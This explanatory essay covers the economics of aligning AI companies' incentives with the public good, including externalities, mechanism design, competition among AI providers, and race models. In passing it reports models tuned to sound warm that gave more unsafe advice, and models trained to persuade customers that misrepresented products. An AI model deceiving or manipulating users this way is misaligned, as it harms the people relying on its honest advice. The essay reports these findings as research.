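# Aligning Private Interest with the Public Good in AI Development: Markets, Rules and Public Discourse

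## When private interest serves the public and when it fails

Companies that build artificial intelligence earn money by releasing capable products early and by being liked. The public also wants useful products, but it has a stake in things no customer pays for, such as the safety of people who never use the product and honest information about large risks. Aligning these interests is partly an economic problem and partly a legal and political one. The problem is most acute for *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

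Economists have long argued that, under the right conditions, competition aligns private interest with the public interest without anyone having to arrange it.

### Smith's argument and its modern form

Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), claimed that private interest often serves the public while arguing against restrictions on imports. A merchant puts his money where it will earn the most, which is where it produces the most value. So each merchant, thinking only of his own gain, tends to raise the output of the whole country, as if "led by an invisible hand". Part of Smith's reasoning was that a merchant can judge his own situation better than any statesman can judge it for him. Smith also had little faith in traders who professed to serve the public good. But he claimed only that a man pursuing his own interest "frequently" serves society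 better than when he means to.

*The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) describes much of the later history of economics as a search for the conditions under which Smith was right. The search led to the *first welfare theorem*, which states that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Pareto efficient* means that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Economists usually credit the theorem in its present form to Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu, writing in the 1950s.

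A loaf of bread shows how private interest can serve the public. Suppose the loaf costs a baker $2 to make and is worth $3 to a customer. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they trade, and competition from other bakers pushes the price down toward $2. If the loaf is worth only $1 to the customer, they don't trade, which is the right outcome because the loaf costs more to make than it is worth. Private and social gains match here because the baker bears all the costs, and the customer gets all the benefits and knows what they are buying.

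If any of these conditions is missing, the result may not hold. In *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, the historian of economics Mark Blaug lists the usual exceptions: externalities, public goods, economies of scale and imperfect information. Stiglitz doubts economists' long-held view that these are isolated faults that a pollution fine or a congestion toll could fix. He and Bruce Greenwald showed that economies with imperfect information and missing markets (some risks, for instance, cannot be insured) are inefficient even by a standard that allows for those limits.

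Efficiency is also a modest goal, because an economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient. A second measure, *social welfare*, helps in judging policy. Here it means the sum of gains and losses to everyone affected.

### How AI development breaks the conditions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes a mismatch between what is profitable for AI companies and the level of risk reduction that would be best for society (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). According to the report, private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source".

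Some of those harms are *externalities*, costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that the parties to it therefore ignore. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm but had no part in the deal between the user and the developer. The economist Eric Maskin notes in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* that when externalities are significant, the theorem does not apply and a competitive equilibrium is typically not Pareto optimal.

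Some externalities are much harder to fix than others. In the essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, a free-market economist trained at the University of Chicago ranks them, starting with a noisy bakery whose owner can bargain with a few neighbors, perhaps by offering free bread. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, there are too many neighbors to bargain with, but the city government can measure the pollution and act. Pollution that crosses borders requires agreement between governments. The problem is harder still when the benefits come now and the damage comes later, because politicians have short horizons, and hardest when people cannot agree whether there is any harm at all. The economist places the risk of human extinction from AI among these hardest cases. One reader replied that bargaining also requires secure property rights, which an AI takeover could destroy along with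 the governments that enforce them. The essay's conclusion holds only for someone who already thinks smarter-than-human AI is a grave danger, as its author grants. The ranking is useful even without that premise. AI-assisted fraud, for example, can cross borders and leave little trace of which product made it possible.

Buyers often cannot check what they are getting. Economists call it *asymmetric information* when one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. AI developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Published test scores only partly fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting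 conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Buyers who can't see the difference in the scores won't pay extra for a safer model, so a firm that spends money on safety gets little back.

Private interest can also fail the public when firms race to be first. The baker profits by making something worth more than it costs. A firm that wins a race to a new capability earns part of its profit by getting there before its rivals, and that part comes at their expense. Having the product a month earlier may be worth a great deal to the firm but little to society. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments face a similar choice when they regard AI as strategically important. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation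 by Insurance Work?*, also counts a race for market share among the industry's distortions and says it unbalances research spending. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues that insurers could correct such distortions, so he has a stake in the conclusion, although the company did not fund the study.

The theorem also requires that no seller be large enough to set its own terms. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few firms can afford, and Bengio and colleagues use an estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Applications in medicine, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, so a flaw in one model can spread through everything built on it. Even in a concentrated market, a few large firms can compete fiercely on speed while their customers have too few alternatives to punish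 poor quality.

### Where the market does pay for safety

None of this means that firms lack commercial reasons to make AI safe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what those reasons amount to in a simple supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, say travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency suffers. Its cost per unit of output is

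$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much accidents hurt, *k* is the agency's own investment in safety training and *n* is the provider's. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general training data suit the agency's task less well than its own, and *β* reflects how quickly more data reduce accidents.

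The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Competition promotes safety in this way, but stronger competition can also cut profits so far that total safety spending falls. The provider, however, may spend too little. Its work makes every agency safer, but it has to bargain with each one over the fee, so it collects only part of the value it creates.

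The encouraging half of this depends on accidents costing the firm that deploys the AI. In Tsoy's model, buyers will pay for safety when they bear the damage themselves. This finding applies much less to people harmed by a chatbot that someone else deployed. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

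The provider in Tsoy's model has a problem that recurs across AI safety research. A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep others from using. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the examples of a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. Knowledge about safety is largely a public good too. If a lab finds and publishes a way to stop models from helping with weapons, every other lab can adopt it at no loss to the first. But the first lab paid for the research, and each lab has a reason to free ride by waiting for another to pay. Trout adds that the costs of such research come before anyone knows whether it will work.

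Safety knowledge is only partly a public good, because a lab can keep its findings secret and sometimes has decent reasons to. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance a model's capabilities, so sharing them may spread abilities with military uses. They add that free riding would matter less if a great power gained so much from safety that it paid for the work whatever others did.

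### A worked example

Suppose a lab can release a model now or wait until it has finished testing. Early release earns the lab 10 but causes expected harm of 40 (the average over all possible outcomes). The lab bears 4 of that harm in repairs and lost goodwill, so it gains 10 − 4 = 6 and releases early. Society as a whole loses 40 − 10 = 30. The two results differ by 36, which is the harm that falls on other people.

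Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the lab's calculation. The table's third row assumes that 7 of the 10 came purely from beating rivals. The fourth row assumes that 9 of the 40 would fall on the lab's own customers, who would pay that much less if they knew about it.

| Remedy | Lab's earnings from early release | Harm the lab bears | Lab's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 6 |
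| Charge the lab for all the harm | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Remove the prize for speed | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Inform the buyers | 1 | 4 | −3 |

All three remedies stop the release with these numbers, but each can fail with different ones. A charge works only if the lab has the money to pay it. Removing the prize works only if much of the 10 came from being first. Information is the most fragile remedy. If only 3 of the 40 fell on customers, informed customers would pay 3 less, and the lab would still gain 10 − 3 − 4 = 3.

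Safety research aims to reduce the expected harm itself. Suppose spending 5 would cut that harm from 40 to 20. Society should fund the research because it would prevent 20 in harm for 5. But the lab bears only a tenth of the harm, so it would save 2 and decline to spend the 5.

### Writing rules for firms that know more than the regulator

The example makes the remedies look easier than they are, because a regulator would not know the numbers. The lab has the best estimate of the 40 and an incentive to report a smaller one. *Mechanism design* is the study of rules under which self-interested parties with private information produce a chosen outcome. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 economics prize for founding the field. *The design of economic institutions* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of the prize, begins with Smith's invisible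 hand and then discusses what to do when its conditions fail.

Nobel Prize Outreach's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* uses the sale of a piano to explain the difficulty. Erika owns the piano and Peter might buy it, but neither knows what it is worth to the other. They each write down a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If both wrote down their true values, the piano would change hands whenever Peter valued it more. But Erika does better by overstating her value a little, and Peter by understating his. If their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4, so they miss out on smaller gains. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary arrangement can avoid all such losses, and that in this setting none does better on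 average than this one.

Economists call a rule *incentive-compatible* when honest or compliant behavior is each party's most profitable choice. Suppose a regulator holds back any model whose developer reports high expected harm. The lab in the example would lose 6 by being honest, so it lies. Now suppose an inspection catches a false report one time in four. Even if the lab keeps its 6 when caught, lying becomes unprofitable once the fine exceeds 24, because a quarter of 24 is 6. If inspectors catch only one lie in twenty, the fine has to exceed 120. Much of AI policy depends on whether anyone can raise the odds of detection or collect the fine.

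### Why public discussion belongs beside markets

Buyers, investors, staff and voters can reward or punish only what they know about. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that insurers, auditors, large purchasers and investors could all put pressure on AI companies, and that standardized disclosure would make this possible. They do not think market forces are enough on their own, and their formula for valuing an AI investment suggests why. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected private return, which leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately includes it. Even a perfectly informed investor in the example would therefore look at the 4 and could ignore the 36.

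The people who bear the 36 may have no purchase to withhold and no shares to sell, but they can vote and speak out. Both depend on public discussion, which includes reporting, research, testimony from employees, and argument about whether a disputed effect is a harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless or harmful rules and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. People settle how much proof is enough through public argument. That argument has an incentive problem too, because the companies with the best information also have a financial stake in what the public concludes.

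People who accept this economics still disagree about what to do. Some think rivalry among AI providers protects users, who can switch to whichever provider serves them best. Others think the rivalry is the danger and want a *common rule*, a limit on the pace of development that binds every lab. Some want developers to be liable for the harm they cause, and others want governments to license competing private bodies to oversee developers. Still others put more trust in disclosure and open argument. Critics of government rules warn of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit. Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions, whether competitive pressure makes companies behave worse and whether reputation and voluntary promises restrain them.

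## The case that competition among AI providers protects users

The most precise argument for competition among AI providers rests on theorems, so its assumptions are explicit. It assumes that no AI company fully shares its users' goals, since a company may want to please advertisers, promote its own products or advance its political views. But if companies have different biases, each has a reason to tell users what the others would rather hide. The economist Tyler Cowen also prefers many rivals, though on broader grounds.

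### One adviser with something to sell

Suppose a drug suits 3 patients in 10 and a doctor can't tell which ones. On her own, her best choice is never to prescribe it, which is right 7 times in 10. A company that profits from every prescription offers her an AI that can tell. If the AI recommended the drug for everyone, she would ignore it. So the company builds one that recommends the drug for every patient it suits and for 3/7 of the others. Half of the recommendations are then correct, which is just enough for her to follow them. The company profits because she now prescribes the drug to 6 patients in 10 instead of none, but she is still right only 7 times in 10.

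In what economists call *Bayesian persuasion*, a sender commits in advance to a policy about what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the policy responds as well as she can. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) uses this model to work out how much a user can gain from a single AI with a different goal. The user guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and the AI's payoff is the number of times she guesses "yes". If the answers are independent of one another, she does no better than she would without the AI. If they are related, the AI can give her some useful information, but her score never exceeds 1.5 times what she would get alone. Even this limit assumes that when several policies serve the AI's goal equally well, it chooses the one that helps her most.

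### Several advisers with different interests

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can consult several AIs. She has to choose an action, and the result depends on facts she doesn't fully know, such as what is wrong with a patient. Her *utility* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the outcome is for her. Each provider has useful information and a utility of its own, which also depends on what she does. The game has three steps:

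1. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its AI responds to anything the user might write. In practice, this means training a model and releasing it.
2. The user finds out what the rules are like and decides how to question the AIs.
3. She talks to them, updates her beliefs and acts. She and the providers then receive their payoffs.

The central assumption is the *convex hull condition*, which holds when a weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own goal. Formally, there are weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action $a$ and every state of the world $y$

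$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the user's utility, $U_i$ is the utility of provider $i$, $k$ is the number of providers and $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed gap. The constant does no harm, because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which one is best. No single provider has to be close to the user's goal, and nobody has to know the weights.

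Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor and AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies and three equally common kinds of patient, each of which does best on a different company's drug. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and a wrong one 0.45. Each company values a prescription as she does, plus 0.3 if it is for the company's own drug. Averaged over the three companies, every drug gets the same bonus of (0.3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor does, with $c = -0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

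If company C had the only AI, it would steer every patient to drug C. The table compares the average payoffs from that with the payoffs from honest advice.

| Advice the doctor follows | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Company C | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug C for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The right drug for each patient | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

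Company C prefers the first row, but A and B would each gain 0.2 by moving to the second. Either can cause that move by releasing an honest AI, which the doctor will then use. Company A would gain even more from an AI that is only slightly more honest than C's and otherwise favors drug A. But B can beat that offer in the same way, much as shops undercut each other's prices, and this competition has no stable stopping point until the doctor gets the right drug every time.

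### Three guarantees and their assumptions

The general proof follows the same logic. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching on its own to the advice that a perfectly aligned AI would give, so the providers' weighted average payoff doesn't rise either. That average tracks the user's payoff to within $\varepsilon$, both in equilibrium and after the switch. So the user is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned AI.

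Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In the simplest, the user talks to all the AIs and makes the best use of what she learns. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee then holds in every equilibrium, provided that a perfectly aligned AI could show her exactly which action is best. This condition ensures that she learns the same thing and acts the same way whichever provider turns honest.

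Another version allows for a less capable user. She honestly reports her estimate of each option's value in every round of conversation, and at the end she picks better options more often but doesn't always pick the best. Behavioral economists call this *quantal response*. An aligned AI now only has to bring her estimates close to the right values. It can do so if her information and the AI's are *substitutes*, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The guarantee is weakened to allow for her imperfect choices and estimates, and the worst-case allowance for estimates is huge. If she has three options and wants her estimates to be within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time, the paper's formulas require about 180 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

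In the last version, the user evaluates all the AIs beforehand and then uses only the best one. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee then requires no assumption about how much she could learn from an aligned AI. This version is the most convincing of the three because it assumes the least about the conversation and resembles how companies buy software, but it relies heavily on the evaluation.

All three depend on providers responding to one another, so asking several biased sources isn't enough. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defense attorney. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to hers, so the convex hull condition holds. But suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on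 the prior odds. The defense attorney passes off half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2. A prosecutor who knew what the defense was doing could double the prosecution's payoff, from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing who is guilty. Passing off some innocent defendants as guilty would raise it further, but only until the defense responded by exposing the truth.

AI companies might not reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite Hossain and colleagues, who showed that even computing one sender's best response to the others is intractable in general.

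### Evidence on the convex hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AIs come closer to a user's goal than any single AI does. One test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model played the user, scoring each scenario from 0 to 100 under instructions to judge like an ordinary person with common sense. The researchers had another model reword those instructions in 100 ways, which produced 100 AI personas whose judgments all differed slightly from the user's. They fitted the best weighted combination of personas on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The combination of all 100 had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona's.

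A second test used real people's average film ratings from the MovieLens dataset as the user's goal. The best combination of personas cut the error by 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to sum to 1. A plain average of the personas did badly on both datasets, and on the films it did worse than the best single persona. The results were similar when the personas started from six different outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

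The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to Pew Research surveys from members of the public and from nine language models. For four survey panels on different topics, the researchers drew 50 respondents at random and tried to reproduce each one's answers from a mixture of the models' answers. The best mixture consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

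These results support the condition less than they seem to. The theorems require the gap to be small for every action in every situation, but the tests measured the average error. The personas in the first two tests also differed because of wording and assigned outlooks, while the theory is about companies with different commercial interests.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the market, with up to five or six providers and small tables of payoffs. In some runs, the providers took turns changing their AIs until none could gain by another change. The researchers also searched for the worst equilibrium for the user. Her payoff never fell below the guaranteed level, though it sometimes equaled it. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a significant gain, so a market might not need many rivals to benefit users.

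### Shared biases and agreements between providers

The convex hull condition fails when all providers share a bias, because no weighted average of their interests can remove it. Suppose the doctor only has to decide whether to prescribe a drug, and all three companies earn the extra 0.3 from any prescription, whatever the brand. Say 60% of patients need the drug, and the doctor again gets 0.6 for a right decision and 0.45 for a wrong one. If the AIs reveal nothing, she prescribes to everyone and averages 0.54, while each company gets 0.84. An honest AI would raise her payoff to 0.6 but cut each company's to 0.78. No company therefore has a reason to offer an honest AI, and adding ten more companies with the same interest would not change that.

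AI companies plausibly have some interests like this. For example, those that charge by use all earn more when people hand over more of their work to AI, whether or not that is good for those people.

Technical mistakes can be shared too. Collina and colleagues suggest that if every developer aims at the user's goal and misses at random, the errors should average out. But by their formula, with three actions, three states of the world and a tolerated gap of 0.1, it takes 295 AIs to be 95% sure of having enough. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is conservative, but it also assumes that the errors are independent, and developers who train on much the same data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

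Some evidence suggests that leading models remain different from one another. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers are converging in overall performance while keeping distinct relative strengths, and that people use a variety of models. This is encouraging for choice, but it concerns only what the models are good at, and companies whose models have different strengths can still want the same thing from their users.

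Collusion can do damage even when companies' interests differ. Suppose the example of the three rival drugs also included a fourth kind of patient, who does slightly better on no drug (0.6) than on any of the three (0.55). If the companies agreed to spread these patients evenly among their drugs, each company's average payoff from them would be 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65 instead of 0.6. Without an agreement this wouldn't last, because each company could win the doctor over with a slightly more honest AI that sent the remaining patients to its own drug. The theorems don't cover such agreements, because in an equilibrium each provider chooses alone. This omission is significant because only a handful of companies can train leading models.

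### Many users and personalized models

Real AI products serve millions of people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that much depends on whether a provider can treat them differently. A provider can do this with a chatbot that remembers its users, but not with a model that anyone can download, because everyone gets the same one.

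A version of their main example shows why this matters. Two users each face ten equally likely options. The right one gives 0.9, a wrong one gives nothing and staying out gives 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.09 on average, so without advice both stay out. Two providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 stays out, and the same holds for provider 2 with the users swapped. If each provider has to offer both users the same AI, helping one user also helps the other. A provider that advises honestly then gains 1/3 but loses 2/3, so both providers keep quiet and each user gets 0.1 instead of 0.9.

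With personalized AIs, provider 1 informs user 1 and provider 2 informs user 2. Both users get 0.9. Each provider gets 1/3, instead of the 2/3 it would get if both stayed silent, but each gains by informing its favored user whatever the other does. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which competition lowers prices when firms can charge each customer a different price.

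When providers personalize their AI for each user, the guarantee needs only a modest extension of the convex hull condition. Each provider's goal has to split into separate parts, one for each user, and for every user, some weighted sum of the providers' parts has to come close to that user's goal. The guarantee also still holds when new users with awkward preferences arrive. When everyone gets the same AI, Collina and colleagues need a much stronger condition, in which each provider's goal is close to a weighted sum of its users' goals. The drug companies would fail this condition, since no doctor wants to prescribe a drug to increase its maker's profits. Even where the condition holds, one new user can break the guarantee for everyone else.

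The researchers checked both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The error was about 30–40% larger for the stronger condition. Among political groups, the "very conservative" were consistently the hardest to match. Adding providers helped in every case, although the models only answered survey questions and weren't competing for users.

Personalization also has a drawback that the theorems leave out, because they assume that each user knows how her own version of the AI behaves. If everyone gets a different version, a user can learn less from reviews, published tests and other people's experience, and has to do more of the checking herself.

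### Users who cannot judge the advice

The case for competition is weakest when users can't tell good advice from bad. Company A releases an honest AI only because the doctor will notice that it is better. If she judges by tone, Company A gains more from improving the tone than from making the AI honest. The experiment in which warm-sounding models made more errors yet scored about the same on benchmarks suggests that this could easily happen. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that models trained to win over simulated customers began to misrepresent the products.

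Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their model are idealized, because these users draw correct conclusions from everything they hear. They also note that the assumption of a fixed conversation rule may become less realistic as AI systems carry more memory from one session to the next. An evaluation is a good guide only while the AI keeps behaving as it did when tested, and a provider that runs the model on its own servers can change it after the contract is signed.

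One remedy is to have an intermediary judge providers for users. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform that sends each query to the cheapest provider that can meet a set quality standard. Providers bid their costs, and the winner's pay depends on the second-lowest cost among qualified providers, so none gains by overstating its own. Over time, nearly all queries go to the cheapest qualified provider, whose profit shrinks to its cost advantage over the runner-up.

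This protects users on price if someone can measure quality. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), which proposes a similar auction, says that automated checks make such measurement feasible in fields such as coding and information retrieval. Fields without established measures need further progress in evaluation first. Competition therefore works best when answers are easy to check, but users most need protection when they can't judge an answer themselves, such as whether a medical or legal opinion is sound.

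### Competition among the businesses that buy AI

Many people meet AI through a business that has bought it from a provider. Tsoy's travel agencies, which lose money when their chatbot gives bad advice, have a direct reason to evaluate what they buy. Their rivalry pushes safety spending above the level that would maximize the industry's profits, because an agency counts the customers it wins from its rivals as a gain, while for the industry as a whole they are only a transfer. The model also gives the size of the effect. Dividing Tsoy's expression for what a small cut in costs is worth to one agency by the corresponding expression for the industry gives

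$$\frac{\text{value to the agency}}{\text{value to the industry}} = \frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

where $m$ is the number of agencies and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and $\gamma = 0.8$, the ratio is about 3.7. If accidents fall in proportion to safety training ($\beta = 1$), each agency aims for about 1.9 times as much training as would be best for joint profits.

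Most of that apparent excess is good for customers. When customers' gains count as well as profits, the agencies exceed the best level by only about 9%. But more competition isn't always better. Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about a fifth, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

The provider keeps only part of the value of its safety work, so it can do far less safety training than would be best for joint profits. With a flat subscription, half the bargaining power and $\rho = 0.5$, for example, it does a quarter of that amount. As long as the agencies also train the model themselves, they make up the difference, and the chatbots end up just as safe at a higher cost. If the agencies have stopped doing their own training, any shortfall by the provider makes the chatbots less safe.

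Tsoy also sketches a market with several competing providers. Competition lowers the fees that agencies pay but does not change the level of safety, because a rival's offer strengthens an agency's bargaining position without making extra safety more valuable. Agencies that switch to an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, generally end up with less safety training in total because they lose the provider's contribution. In Tsoy's analysis, then, the pressure for safety comes from competition among the businesses that bear the cost of accidents, and competition among AI developers adds little. Minimum safety standards do raise safety, although they backfire in some other economic models.

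The model leaves out catastrophic risk partly because its assumptions about accidents don't fit such risk. Tsoy assumes that accidents are relatively minor errors that become steadily rarer as developers add training data, and that they cost little compared with the value of the business. Neither assumption suits a disaster that has never happened and could cost more than the whole industry is worth. An agency can't learn from a run of such events, and it has little reason to pay to prevent losses far larger than it could ever cover.

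### People who are not customers

Even a perfect version of this market would protect only the users that providers compete for. In the theorems, success means that the user gets what she wants. If she wants to defraud someone or make intimate images of a person without consent, an AI perfectly aligned with her would help, and a provider that refuses may lose her to a competitor.

The same limit applies to accidents. The lab in the earlier example gains 10 by releasing a model before it has finished testing, at an expected harm of 40. The lab bears 4 of that harm and its customers bear 9. Competition for well-informed customers can make the lab take the 9 into account. The other 27 falls on people who are not customers, so a safer rival could not win business from them.

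## The case that the race to be first needs a common limit on speed

Rivalry that protects users can still endanger everyone, because labs compete on speed as well as quality. In the earlier example, a lab that released a model before finishing its tests earned 10, of which 7 came from beating rivals. Suppose there are two labs. If both release early, neither beats the other, so each earns only 3, bears 4 of the harm and ends up with −1. Both would do better if both finished testing, because each would then get 0.

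But neither lab will wait on its own. A lab that releases early while its rival is still testing gets 10 − 4 = 6, and the rival loses 7 in business. Releasing early is therefore each lab's best choice whatever the other does, so the labs face a *prisoner's dilemma*, even though customers may be happy with both products. A common rule that made both labs wait would leave each better off by 1 and spare everyone else 72 in harm.

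Most later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in the model has a level of skill and decides how much progress to give up for safety. The team that makes the most progress wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful that team was. The danger can rise when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another or, surprisingly, when they know more about one another's abilities.

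### How fast a racing lab goes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the forces that make labs race and works out how strong each would have to be to do so. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms top human scientists in every field. Each of $N$ labs chooses what share $x$ of its computing power to devote to making its AI models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

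Gan measures the danger as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't occurred already. Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds months at each level. Let $V$ be the net hazard avoided by one more month of delay. In the main version of the model, $V$ is positive and is larger when labs spend more on capability research.

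Each lab tries to maximize

$$U_n = e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)}\; e^{-rT(x_n)}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, where $H(x)$ is the total hazard over the period if every lab chooses share $x$. The second reduces the value of money that comes later, where $T$ is the lab's arrival date at the end of the period and $r$ is the monthly discount rate. The last is what the lab is worth at the end: an amount $B$ that it gets anyway, plus a prize $\Pi$ for commercial leadership, which it wins with probability

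$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T(x_n)}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T(x_m)}}$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$.

Suppose all the labs are moving at the same speed, and one of them considers arriving slightly earlier. Per month saved, three things change:

1. The total hazard rises by $V/N$, because this lab is only one of $N$ sources of danger.
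2. The lab gains $r$ by getting its money sooner.
3. Its chance of winning the prize rises by $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$. As a proportion of what the lab expects to be worth, this is a gain of $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of the whole industry's final value.

The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the two gains. Setting $V/N = r + \kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ and multiplying by $N$ gives

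$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Under a common rule, every lab arrives at the same time, so nobody's odds improve and the prize no longer rewards speed. The rule also takes all of the hazard into account instead of one lab's share. Labs that set the rule to maximize their joint profits would therefore stop speeding up at

$$V = r$$

Gan's main case has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$. The racing condition is then 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month. A racing lab will slow down by a month only if the delay cuts the hazard by 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

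| Situation | V where labs stop speeding up (% a month) | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
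| A common rule binds all three | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. Capability still advances because Gan assumes the labs' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot of research. A milder rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would leave 7.7% for research and lower the probability of catastrophe to 47%.

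### What the numbers depend on

These results describe a scenario, and Gan says where the inputs come from. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75% are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the discount rate and the prize's share of the industry's value. Nobody has measured $\kappa$ either. Gan chose the value that makes racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and that half is also an assumption. The model shows that if delay is as valuable as Gan assumes and labs still go that fast, impatience and the neglect of harm to rivals aren't enough to explain their speed, but it can't prove that labs race because of the prize.

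The most important assumption is how much delay reduces the risk. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, again taking the 40% from the AI Futures Project. If nobody learned anything from safety research, delay would only lengthen exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. The case for a speed limit therefore fails for anyone who doubts that an extra year would produce much useful safety work, however dangerous they think AI is.

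A lower risk weakens the case for a limit but doesn't remove it. When Gan refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25%, racing labs slow down by a month only if that saves 1.7% in hazard. This threshold is about 7 times the common rule's, compared with 33 times in the earlier fit. The common rule cuts the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier fit.

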